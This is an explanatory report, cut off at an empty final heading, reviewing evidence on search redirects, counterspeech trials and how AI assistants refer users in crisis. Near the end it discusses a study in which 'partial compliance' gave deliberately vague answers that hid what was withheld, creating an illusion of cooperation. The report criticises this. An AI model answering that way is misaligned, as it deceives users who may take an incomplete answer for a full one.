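Studies of behaviour usually need a platform's help or access to public posts. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* (Saltman, Kooti and Vockery, 2023) describes an A/B test that Facebook ran with organisations that counter extremism. In such a test, a platform shows something to one group of users, withholds it from a similar group, and compares what the two groups do next. The participants had engaged with Islamist terrorist content, so they were few but of high concern. Outside researchers can rarely find such people, let alone see what they do afterwards.

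Facebook's search prompt for neo-Nazi terms led to 25 conversations, according to Moonshot's evaluation. An A/B test of the prompt could have shown how many of the 25 people would have looked for help without it.

The largest trial with published effect sizes took place on X in Nigeria (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*). It included 73,136 users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts expressing hatred of a Nigerian ethnic group. The researchers sorted them into clusters of people who often mentioned one another and assigned them at random, mostly by cluster, to a treatment or control group. From November 2023 to April 2024, users in the treatment group could receive advertisements with a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. A language model trained on Nigerian posts counted each user's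 hate posts before, during and after the campaign.

Users in the treatment group produced 2.5% fewer hate posts than those in the control group. If the campaign had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. X delivered the advertisement to only 45.8% of the treatment group, and the researchers estimate a reduction of 5.5% among people who received it. About three-quarters of the reduction persisted over the four months after the campaign ended.

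This is good evidence that a short message can change behaviour for months, but it isn't clear that the users became less hateful. Those in the treatment group also posted 4.6% less overall, so hate did not shrink as a share of their posts. Perhaps the video made them reconsider what they shared, or repeated advertisements made X less enjoyable. The researchers had not planned the analysis of total posting, but it matters for interpreting the main result.

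The campaign reduced hate posts by 3.2% among users whose posts had contained a below-average share of hate. Jahani and colleagues found no significant effect among the more hateful half, but they could have missed a small one.

The more hateful users may still have lost some of their audience. The researchers looked at 400 accounts that participants had often reposted before the campaign. Participants' reposts of an account's hateful content fell by 2.9% for each additional percentage point of its audience in the treatment group. Reposts by people outside the trial fell by 2.1% per point, although the evidence for that was weaker. At these rates, hate reposts would have fallen by about half, given the actual size of the treated audience. The researchers suggest that X showed the posts to fewer people once treated users stopped spreading them.

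Buerger (2024) notes in *Counterspeech*, a review of research on replies to hateful speech, that most people who write such replies are trying to influence onlookers, and that changing the original speaker's mind seems to be harder. The Redirect Method attempts the harder task of changing the searcher's own mind, because only the searcher sees the advertisement.

Research on Reddit comes closer to this situation because it follows the person who receives the reply. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people who used hate speech in their first comment on one of 104 hateful forums. Using 16,513 matched sets of three, they compared newcomers who received a reply opposing the hate speech with those who received another kind of reply or none. Newcomers who received opposition were less likely to keep posting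 in the forum, whereas hateful replies made people more likely to stay.

The researchers suspect that the newcomers who left were toying with hateful beliefs but not yet committed to them. If so, the result supports Jigsaw's idea of a "window of opportunity" in which people are still exploring an ideology. But the study was not a randomised trial. Matching can only account for differences that the researchers could measure, and an unmeasured difference may have made some newcomers both more likely to attract opposition and more likely to leave. Opposition was also hard to identify. The researchers used a language model to label the replies, and three people who labelled a sample by hand agreed only moderately with one another.

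People who leave a forum may stay in the movement. Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, warned in USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024), an article about an earlier version of the study, that hostile replies might drive people to more extreme forums where nobody would challenge them. In the later version, newcomers were no more or less likely to stay when a reply was hostile, but hostile replies provoked more hostility from them in the same discussion, which a campaign that counted only departures would have missed.

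### Can counter-messages backfire?

People may hold a belief more firmly when someone tries to talk them out of it, which psychologists call reactance. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens to people at higher risk of radicalisation. They recruited 886 American Muslims from an online panel and randomly assigned each to read one of ten short texts. Nine condemned ISIS, each pairing one of three kinds of argument with one of three speakers. The tenth was a neutral passage about political systems. Participants then rated their support for ISIS on a scale from one to seven.

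Overall, the counter-messages slightly reduced support. The most effective was a political message from an ISIS defector, which described the group's leaders as liars who exploit lonely and insecure people for power. Support was about 0.8 points lower among people who read it than among those who read the neutral text.

The researchers identified people at risk by their "need for closure", not their contact with extremists. Need for closure is a preference for certainty over ambiguity, which earlier research had linked to support for political violence. They measured it by asking how far people agreed that they enjoyed a structured life and disliked unpredictable situations. In five of the nine cases, the message's effect was significantly less favourable among people with a greater need for closure. The table gives each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large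 arising by chance if need for closure made no difference to the message's effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Argument | US government | ISIS defector | Imam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious: the Quran forbids such killing | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Social: ISIS has made civilians suffer | 0.10 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Political: its leaders lie for power | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

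Bélanger and colleagues concluded that these five messages had backfired and that governments should avoid counter-narratives, which goes further than their results allow. Their follow-up tests showed that, among people who had read one of the five messages, those with a greater need for closure, or certainty, tended to support ISIS more. But a message backfired only if these people supported ISIS more than similar people who read the neutral text, and the follow-up tests did not compare the two groups directly. The message might just have been less effective among people with a greater need for closure.

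Another weakness is that all nine tests used the same control group of about 90 people. In that group, people with a greater need for closure (a preference for certainty) tended to support ISIS less. This pattern was not statistically significant and could have been a coincidence, but it would have made every message look worse for people with that preference.

The sample was also unusual. More than two-thirds of participants were white and almost half had a postgraduate degree. Average support for ISIS was 3.03 out of 7, which seems far too high for ordinary American Muslims and suggests that some people answered carelessly or lied about who they were. The researchers acknowledged the unusual demographics and recommended repeating the study elsewhere.

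The case for backfire is therefore weak, although the negative results from Indonesia are a reason not to dismiss it. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that counter-messages have less effect on people with entrenched views. The Nigerian trial found no significant effect among the more hateful half of its participants, and the Reddit researchers chose to study newcomers partly because they expected long-standing members to be harder to influence.

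This is a difficulty for the Redirect Method, which selects its audience by keyword. The better a keyword list singles out sympathisers, the more committed the audience is likely to be, and the less the videos may accomplish. A looser list would reach more people whose views are still forming, but also many who do not need the message.

### How much applies to the Redirect Method

The best direct evidence that a Moonshot campaign changed anyone is the Canadian practitioners' favourable judgement of one client, who had months of contact with a counsellor. Any claim about the beliefs or behaviour of people who only watched the videos is an inference from other research.

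A small average benefit is a reasonable guess, but the conditions in the other studies were different. In Nigeria, X showed the advertisements more than 900,000 times to 17,650 people, or about 50 times each over 20 weeks. People who clicked on a Redirect Method advertisement in 2019 watched for 77 seconds on average. One brief encounter might well do less than months of repetition. However, the Redirect Method reaches people while they are searching for extremist material, and those who click have chosen to watch. Jigsaw theorises that people are easier to persuade at that moment, but none of these studies compared a message shown during a search with the same message shown at another time.

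The presence of the extremist material may also matter. Buerger describes a 2018 experiment in which 180 people read an online discussion and added a comment. Their comments were less hostile when the researchers had removed the extreme posts. Leaving the posts in place and adding opposing replies had no significant effect. Forum commenters take cues from one another about what is acceptable, unlike people searching in private. Still, the Redirect Method uses the approach that had no significant effect in this experiment, since its advertisement appears above results that remain available.

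The small size of the campaigns also helps to explain why nobody has detected an effect. The Nigerian trial needed more than 73,000 people, and a record of their posts, to detect a reduction of 2.5%. The white supremacist part of the 2019 American campaign drew only 4,295 clicks in six months, and Moonshot couldn't see what those people did afterwards. Even if the videos had worked as well as the Nigerian advertisements, an evaluation of that campaign would probably have missed the effect. The lack of a measured effect is therefore only weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

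According to the Washington Institute, the 2019 campaign's organisers wanted to make people less likely to consume extremist propaganda or treat it as legitimate. Consumption would have been easier to measure than belief. Google could have withheld the advertisement from a random share of the searches and checked whether people who saw it opened fewer extremist results. Moonshot could not make that comparison alone, because an advertiser only learns what happens to its own advertisement.

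## What do better-measured redirects for other harmful searches show?

Redirects for other harmful searches can reduce repeat attempts even when almost nobody clicks on the help they offer. The best evidence comes from Google because, unlike an outside advertiser such as Moonshot, it can see what people search for next. In 2025 Google changed the notice it shows to people searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and fewer of them searched for it again. A dark-web search engine, a pornography website and several police forces have also tried redirects, with more mixed results.

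These redirects try to get people to stop (deterrence), for instance by telling them that what they want is illegal, and to contact a service that could support them (help-seeking). Evaluators can measure deterrence by counting repeat attempts, and help-seeking by counting clicks and calls. No published evaluation of the Redirect Method counted repeat searches.

### Google's notice on searches for CSAM

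Google introduced its notice in 2013. It appears above the results when a search combines a sexual term with a reference to a child. Google filters CSAM out of the results, which are mainly news and educational pages. In the months before the change, the notice appeared on about 20 million searches a month, including some by people who only wanted to read about a case in the news.

In most countries, the old notice told people that the material was illegal and where to report it. That helped people who had come across CSAM by accident but offered little to those looking for it. Google redesigned the notice with ten outside clinicians and researchers. The new version kept the warning about the law but made anonymous, confidential help most prominent. It linked to a local service such as Stop It Now, a helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children.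 Links for victims and for reporting came lower down.

The new notice went live on 12 February 2025. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in a group that received an intervention with the change in a group that did not. The treated group was 696,653 search sessions from nine countries that got the new notice, including the United States and Germany. The comparison group was 371,673 sessions from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google never showed such a notice. Every session contained at least one search for CSAM, and the researchers checked whether it contained another.

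Suppose, for example, that the share of sessions with a second search fell from 40% to 37% in the treated countries and rose from 40% to 41% in the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of four percentage points, which is the three-point drop plus the one-point rise that the treated countries would presumably have shared. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They seem to have done so before the launch, but the researchers had only about three weeks of data from that period, partly because Google deletes such records after 90 days.

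The estimated fall was 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 5.0, which means about 38 fewer sessions in every thousand went on to a second search. When the researchers left out the countries outside Europe, the fall was 5.6 points. They also tried comparing people in the same country who searched in different languages, such as English and Spanish speakers in the United States, because Google had changed the notice only in the main languages. The comparison would have been useful because both groups live under the same laws and mostly see the same news. But their search habits were already diverging before the launch, so the researchers had to abandon it.

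News events disturbed the main comparison. The effect seemed to shrink in the fifth and sixth weeks, after Danish police arrested a former politician over CSAM and Austrian police moved against "pedo-hunters" who had attacked gay men. Many people in those countries probably searched only once, out of curiosity, which would have lowered the repeat rate in the comparison group and made the new notice look less effective. The episode also shows a weakness of the measure, which can improve because different people are searching, even if nobody has changed their behaviour.

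Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help. This figure seems to include sessions from before the launch, when most of the countries had no such links, so the rate afterwards may have been nearer 0.9%. Even if everyone who clicked would otherwise have searched again, clicks could explain only about a quarter of the 3.8-point fall. If the estimate is right, most of the people who stopped did so without clicking on anything. A few may have dialled a helpline number shown on the screen, which would not have counted as a click.

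Umbach and colleagues left the United Kingdom out of the main analysis because the British notice already had a button for Stop It Now. The notice's old text put reporting first. The share of British sessions in which users clicked on help rose from 0.5% in the month before the redesign to 1.7% in the month after. There was no comparison group, but such a sharp rise suggests that the wording and position of an offer matter, as well as its presence.

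The helplines' own records are consistent with this. The researchers estimate that daily visits to the services' websites rose immediately by about 33 in the United Kingdom, 6 each in Australia and Canada, and 1 in Ireland. The estimate for Germany is 58, but it is very imprecise, and the German service may have been advertising on social media at the same time. It isn't known how many visitors went on to get counselling.

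The study compares a new notice with an old one, so the 3.8 points measure the improvement over the old version, not the effect of having a notice at all. Google changed the wording, layout and links together, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered. The researchers could follow people only until the end of a session, which might last a few minutes or a day, so they couldn't distinguish someone who gave up from someone who left Google for a dark-web browser.

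### Is a warning better than no warning?

Jeremy Prichard, a criminal lawyer at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues tested this more directly with decoy websites that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography, which they used in place of CSAM for ethical reasons. They randomly assigned visitors to see a warning or not. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) note in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that some of the warnings halved visits. According to Umbach and colleagues, both threatening and therapeutic messages put people off. However, the samples were modest, and people looking for illegal material may be more determined than people looking for legal pornography that resembles it.

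Pornhub provides evidence on a much larger scale, but from a weaker study design. In February 2021, it began showing British users a warning and a referral to the Stop It Now helpline when they searched for terms associated with CSAM. In March 2022, it added reThink, a scripted chatbot that offered to put people in touch with the helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) assessed both for the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that built the chatbot.

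Very few people took up the offer. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times by the end of August 2023. Users asked it for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to Stop It Now's website 490 times. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the chatbot or the warning had probably prompted. That is one contact for every 41,000 appearances. Facebook's prompt for neo-Nazi searches led to one conversation for every 2,300. The true number of helpline contacts is probably higher, since the helpline could count only people who mentioned what they had seen. People who search for CSAM also have more reason than people who search for neo-Nazi content to fear identifying themselves, even to an anonymous service.

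Not all of the 68 contacts were requests for help. Some callers were frightened that they were on a watch list or would go to prison, and several said that it had never happened before. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so they could keep browsing. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, so some of the frightened callers may not have been looking for CSAM. Chatbot use peaked at 10 pm, when the helpline was closed. Moonshot's Canadian partners had the same problem with people who wanted to talk in the evening.

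The evidence on repeat searches is more encouraging but inconclusive. In 82% of the sessions with a warning, the user triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these users "desisters", but they had no data from before the warning, so they could not tell how many would have searched only once anyway. They also tracked sessions by browser cookie, so someone who came back in a private window would be counted as a new user. Many users stayed on the site and watched legal videos instead, which is arguably a success if they would otherwise have kept looking for CSAM.

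The researchers also compared the same month in three successive years. Searches that triggered the warning made up 0.101% of British searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, 0.080% in July 2022, when there was also a chatbot, and 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was temporarily switched off. We would expect this pattern if the chatbot had a small deterrent effect. But much else can change in a year, and Pornhub had reworded the warning twice shortly before July 2023. After the chatbot returned in August, the share of such searches did not differ significantly from its level when there was only a warning, although the period after its return was short.

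Interest in the chatbot also faded, most noticeably after the first three months. Requests for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared. The researchers suspect that many people saw it repeatedly and learned to ignore it, and they suggest changing the message for people who have seen it before.

### Which wording leads people to help?

Ahmia is a search engine for websites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. It blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms and shows a warning page instead of results. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the text of that page, which linked to a free, anonymous self-help programme called ReDirection.

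They wrote eight warnings on four themes: the legal consequences of viewing CSAM, the harm to children, the user's ability to change, and the distress that viewing it can cause the viewer. Each theme had a negative version about risks or obstacles and a positive version about the benefits of getting help. A ninth, neutral message described the programme. For 70 days from September 2025, Ahmia showed a different message each day. On every tenth day, it instead chose one of the nine at random for each search, so that a busy weekend or a news story would not skew the comparison.

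On the seven random days, people clicked on 12.2% of the neutral messages and on a higher share of each of the eight warnings. The most effective was the negative message about harm, which read in part "searching for and viewing sexual images of children adds to that harm" and had an implied click-through rate of about 20%. The messages about distress were the least effective, and the lowest rate among them was roughly 13%.

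This is surprising because people in an earlier survey had rated messages about distress and self-control as the most likely to make someone seek help, and messages about harm and the law as better at making people stop. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that a blunt message interrupts people who are concentrating on a search, whereas people answering a survey have time to reflect. The result suggests that asking people what would work is an unreliable way to choose a message.

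The click-through rate for the whole campaign was 15.7%, compared with 8.7% in the 70 days before it. Besides changing the wording, Ahmia had simplified the page and made the link to ReDirection more prominent. Even the neutral message had a higher click-through rate than the old page, which suggests that the new layout accounts for about half of the improvement.

The campaign had no detectable effect on how often people searched for banned terms. Such searches made up 15.8% of all searches both before and during the campaign, and no message did better than the neutral one. After allowing for earlier trends, the researchers' estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about an eighth in the odds that a search contained a banned term. So the campaign may have had a modest deterrent effect that they could not detect.

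### Police advertisements against cyberattacks

British police have used search advertising, with a method they adapted from counter-radicalisation, against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or server with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as "booters" sell them cheaply, mostly to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. From December 2017 to June 2018, when people aged 16 to 24 in the United Kingdom searched for these services, the National Crime Agency used Google advertisements to tell them that booting was illegal.

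*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) used decoy servers that record attacks to compare the number of attacks on British and American targets. Attacks on British targets had been rising steadily, but the growth almost stopped during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept increasing. The researchers think the advertisements put off newcomers, who have to search for a booter, but not existing customers, who already have one. That would explain why attacks levelled off instead of falling.

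The agency did not rely on people clicking the advertisements. One officer told the researchers that a young person would "not necessarily click on it, but it's there, so we're showing a presence." In January 2018, the advertisements received 517 clicks on about 12,700 impressions, or 4.1%. If the advertisements did limit the growth in attacks, they may have deterred many people who never visited the linked page.

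Later campaigns have not clearly repeated this success. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns by police in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using a difference-in-differences analysis of over two million recorded attacks. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal, relative to similar countries without a campaign, but rose by 30% during the second of two Dutch campaigns. Because these two results point in opposite directions, they look more like noise than effects of the advertisements.

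These results don't show that the advertisements were useless. Attacks vary so much from week to week that even an apparent fall of 27% in Denmark was not statistically significant. The data also record the victim's location, not the attacker's. In records from one booter, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands, so Dutch advertisements could not have reached the people who ordered the rest. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it believed the police had broken its advertising rules.

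The earlier British result may also be partly due to other police work. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the National Crime Agency was visiting young people at home and running workshops for them at around the same time. Such overlap still makes the advertisements hard to evaluate. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against booters, describes advertising alongside website seizures, arrests and messages to users on forums. The National Crime Agency has also launched a set of advertisements on the same day as a joint operation against booters and their customers. Police forces have kept using the method despite this problem. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) lists search advertisements among the measures in a Europol operation that April.

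### Why repeat attempts and clicks can diverge

| Redirect | What it offers | Click-through rate | Change in harmful searches or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's new notice | Legal warning and a helpline | 0.73% of sessions | 3.8 points fewer sessions with a repeat search than under the old notice |
| Ahmia's new warnings | Warning or encouragement, and a self-help programme | 15.7% | None detected |
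| reThink on Pornhub | Legal warning, chatbot and a helpline | 0.02% | Fell over time, but the cause is unclear |
| British police advertisements, 2017–18 | Legal warning and articles on gaming sites | 4.1% in January 2018 | Growth in attacks almost stopped |
| European police advertisements, 2021–22 | Warning and legal alternatives | 6.2% in the first Dutch campaign | No consistent effect |

Google and Ahmia had nearly opposite results, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Google's researchers looked at what happened after someone saw the notice, whereas Ahmia keeps no record of individual users and could only count banned searches across the whole site. Many of those searches came from people who had not yet seen the new message and so could not have responded to it. The difference in clicks is easier to explain, since Ahmia gives people no results to look at instead,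 and they may feel safer asking for help on a network that hides who they are.

A message can apparently both deter people and get them to seek help, and how threatening or kind it sounds is a poor guide to which it will do better. On Google, repeat searches fell after the company gave more prominence to help, although it kept the legal warning. On Ahmia, the most reproachful message led the most people to the self-help programme.

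The police studies have the advantage of measuring the harm itself. A teenager who ignored the advertisement and found a booter through a friend would still have added to the number of attacks, whereas Google doesn't track what people do after they leave its search engine. But many other things affect the number of attacks, so a small benefit is hard to find. Google's measure is much more sensitive because it is taken so close to the intervention, but for the same reason it reveals less about what people eventually did.

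These findings raise the possibility that the Redirect Method also influenced some people who saw an advertisement but did not click. In most campaigns, more than 95% of impressions did not lead to a click. Such an effect seems less likely for the Redirect Method than for the messages from Google and the police, which people could understand at a glance because they plainly said that what the person was doing was illegal. Someone who scrolled past one of Moonshot's ambiguous advertisements would not have learned that anyone disagreed with them. Facebook's prompt had a better chance of working without a click because it carried an explicit warning.

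Searches about suicide differ because there is no offence to deter and the person may already want help. Google shows a similar notice on these searches, and Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that people click on such notices more often than on the one for CSAM. Fear of the police probably explains some of the gap. A high click-through rate doesn't show that a notice leads more people to use a crisis line, since some who click would have looked up the number themselves.

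## How do AI assistants redirect users now, and do users follow?

When a user seems suicidal, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini encourage the person to seek help and display a link to a helpline. Their makers describe these features in some detail, but no figures appear to be public on how many users tap the link or contact the helpline. The closest evidence is a survey of 53 people who had turned to an AI system in a crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, although most took some other step that may have helped.

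### From a message to a helpline

When a user tells Claude that she no longer wants to be alive, Claude writes the reply, but Anthropic says a separate detection system decides whether to show a crisis banner. Claude can therefore suggest a helpline even if the detection system misses the signs, and the banner can appear even if Claude misses them.

Anthropic shapes the reply partly through the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before every conversation, and partly through training that rewards appropriate answers. It wants Claude to respond with compassion and point the woman towards a helpline, a professional, or a trusted friend or relative. The banner lets her chat with a trained person, phone a helpline (the Samaritans in Britain) or look up other local services.

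Anthropic has since added a second resource to the banner, a digital safety plan made by the nonprofit Koko. The user lists her warning signs, things that help her cope, people she can contact and ways to make her surroundings safer. She can do this in about five minutes without an account. She also doesn't have to talk to a stranger, which many people in distress are reluctant to do.

According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT similarly may show users a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", with one-click access to a local helpline. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, a page on the screen can trigger the message, as can something the user types. A page is more like one of Moonshot's keywords, because someone may read about suicide for many reasons.

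OpenAI can also change which model answers. In 2025 it planned to send conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying and had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests. That October, OpenAI said it would instead send many of these conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant, so that people would get a good answer sooner.

A message that looks harmless on its own may have a different meaning in light of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

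Google redesigned Gemini's version in April 2026. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of response. If a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel. If it suggests a possible crisis related to suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a simpler card that lets the user, with one touch, call, text or chat with a hotline or visit its website.

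Google keeps the option to contact a hotline visible for the rest of the conversation, but people may stop noticing a card that is always there, as Pornhub's users seem to have done with the reThink chatbot. Anthropic's banner does not return for about two hours, and someone who dismisses it at the start of a conversation might want it an hour later.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a company that connects these systems to helplines. It constantly checks the helplines in its network and matches users with an available service nearby. It covers self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders, according to Reuters.

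Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sends the conversation to the helpline. This protects users' privacy, and many would presumably not contact the helpline if their conversations were shared. But someone who has finally managed to describe their situation to a chatbot must then describe it again to a counsellor.

### How common are these conversations, and how do the models respond?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users each week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people, by Platformer's calculation. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count and that its estimates may change materially.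 Even a tenth of that number, 120,000 people in one week, would be more than twice the number of times Facebook showed its prompt for neo-Nazi searches in all of Moonshot's evaluation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested how often their models respond as intended to such messages. The table gives their results from late 2025. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores are more useful for showing which situations are difficult than for judging today's assistants.

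| Test on suicide and self-harm | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: over 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations | 77% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 91% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| Anthropic: one message that shows clear risk | 97.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 98.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Anthropic: a conversation of several turns | 56% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Anthropic: taking over a real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 91% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

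Anthropic's models rarely failed when a single message made the danger obvious, and they almost never refused harmless questions about suicide, such as questions about prevention research. They did much worse in conversations of several turns, where they had to ask clarifying questions and offer help without being overbearing. In the last test, Claude had to continue a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Some of those replies were poor, so it had to change course.

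The two companies' scores are not comparable because each company wrote its own test and its own definition of a good answer. Clinicians also sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge its models' replies, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore measures how closely the replies matched OpenAI's guidelines, which some clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

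OpenAI also estimates that the October update reduced unsatisfactory replies about self-harm in real use by 65%, but it doesn't say how common they had been. Its 2026 results leave out the starting rates too. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

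Outside researchers have measured more directly how often assistants refer people to help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that general-purpose models gave a crisis referral in 82.9% of trials where the user had suicidal thoughts and 96.7% of trials where the user was planning suicide. Companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner, gave one in only 5.4% of trials involving suicidal thoughts. They often responded without judgement in those same trials, so a sympathetic manner does not indicate whether an app will refer users to help.

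Another group of researchers posed as teenagers who needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use. General-purpose assistants failed to suggest a suitable resource in about 25% of those conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. The failure rate may be higher because companies have worked most on referrals to suicide hotlines, and a teenager who has been assaulted needs a different service.

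Chatbots can also refer users to the wrong place. Scienceline reports that researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health and five general-purpose, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Most gave American emergency numbers. Even after the researchers said where they were, only just over half gave the right number, according to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Because most of the chatbots were specialised apps, the result is weak evidence about the big assistants.

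A regularly updated directory should largely prevent this mistake, which is the practical reason to use a supplier such as ThroughLine. But the directory supplies the banner or card, and the model may still write a different number in its reply. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often the helplines given by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are correct for the user's country and open at the time.

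### Withholding the harmful part

For many dangerous requests there is no helpline to suggest, so the assistant redirects the user by giving a different answer. In OpenAI's approach, called "safe completion", the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to whatever it can safely address. If a man asks how to poison a neighbour's dog that barks all night, the assistant could withhold anything about poison and explain how to complain about the noise. He then gets the safer resource in the reply itself, without having to click on anything.

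OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages give an ordinary request a harmful meaning, and then to calm the situation, refuse details or suggest something safer. This training covers threats against other people as well as self-harm. So ChatGPT already redirects some users who may be violent, although not to a service designed for them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets related goals for conversations about distress. In October 2025, OpenAI revised it to say more explicitly that a model should support users' relationships with other people and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI published sample replies with the change, including one to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear without affirming the belief and suggests breathing and attention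 exercises. It then asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, mentions the 988 crisis line, and ends with a question so that the conversation can continue.

Most research on how users react to such answers has measured their opinions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, which found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than answers that gave information or redirected them.

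Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant read eight questions, together with a motive to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend a particular group. The participant then rated a prepared reply, which took one of five forms:

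- **Direct refusal** declined in a few words.
- **Explained refusal** declined and gave a reason.
- **Redirection** declined and offered information on a related, safer topic.
- **Partial compliance** gave general information but left out anything specific enough to act on, without mentioning that it had done so.
- **Full compliance** answered the question.

People disliked direct refusal most. They liked redirection somewhat better, and refusal with an explanation slightly better still, mainly because it seemed more transparent. Partial compliance was the most popular alternative to a full answer, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did.

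This supports redirecting over refusing flatly, but it doesn't justify adopting whichever answer people like best, since participants preferred full compliance even when they were imagining a malicious motive. Partial compliance may also be popular partly because it hides what the assistant is withholding, since Zheng and colleagues designed it to create an illusion of cooperation. Someone with a legitimate safety question could mistake a deliberately vague answer for a complete one. An assistant can avoid that by saying which part it won't help with, though it would lose some of the goodwill.

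The participants were also role-playing. They had no stake in the answer and could not argue, rephrase the question or try another assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether a redirect makes anyone abandon a harmful plan.

### The tool for violent extremism

ThroughLine's planned tool would extend referrals to users who show signs of violent extremism, but it was at an earlier stage than the first headlines suggested. On 2 April 2026, Kaye reported for Reuters that ChatGPT users with such tendencies "will be directed" to human and chatbot support. A version of the story dated 13 April says that they "could be directed in the future" and includes users of other AI platforms. OpenAI confirmed that it works with ThroughLine but would not comment further, and Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond. None of the three had publicly committed to using the tool.

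Taylor said that ThroughLine was working with experts on the tool's chatbot rather than relying on the general training data behind ordinary language models. It was also talking with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch. Under the proposal, the Call would provide guidance and ThroughLine would build the chatbot.

Even the intended users were not fully settled. Taylor spoke of helping AI platforms support the people they flag. Galen Lamphere-Englund, a counterterrorism adviser who represents the Call, hoped to offer the product to moderators of gaming forums and to parents and carers. Those users would be worried about someone else, and would need advice on what to say to that person more than a conversation about their own beliefs.

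Taylor had also not decided what would happen after a referral. The options included alerting the authorities about dangerous users, and he said any decision would take into account the risk of provoking those users. Henry Fraser, who studies AI at Queensland University of Technology, thought the idea was good and necessary but said its success might depend on the follow-up and on the services to which users are referred. Moonshot's Canadian programme supports his point, because its counselling teams had limited capacity and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could send far more people than they could handle.

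Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the Christchurch Call Foundation is also working with Digital Public Square, another nonprofit, on a benchmark for how chatbots handle conversations about violent extremism. Such a benchmark would test the assistant's own replies, which matter even when there is no specialised service to refer people to.

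### What the law requires

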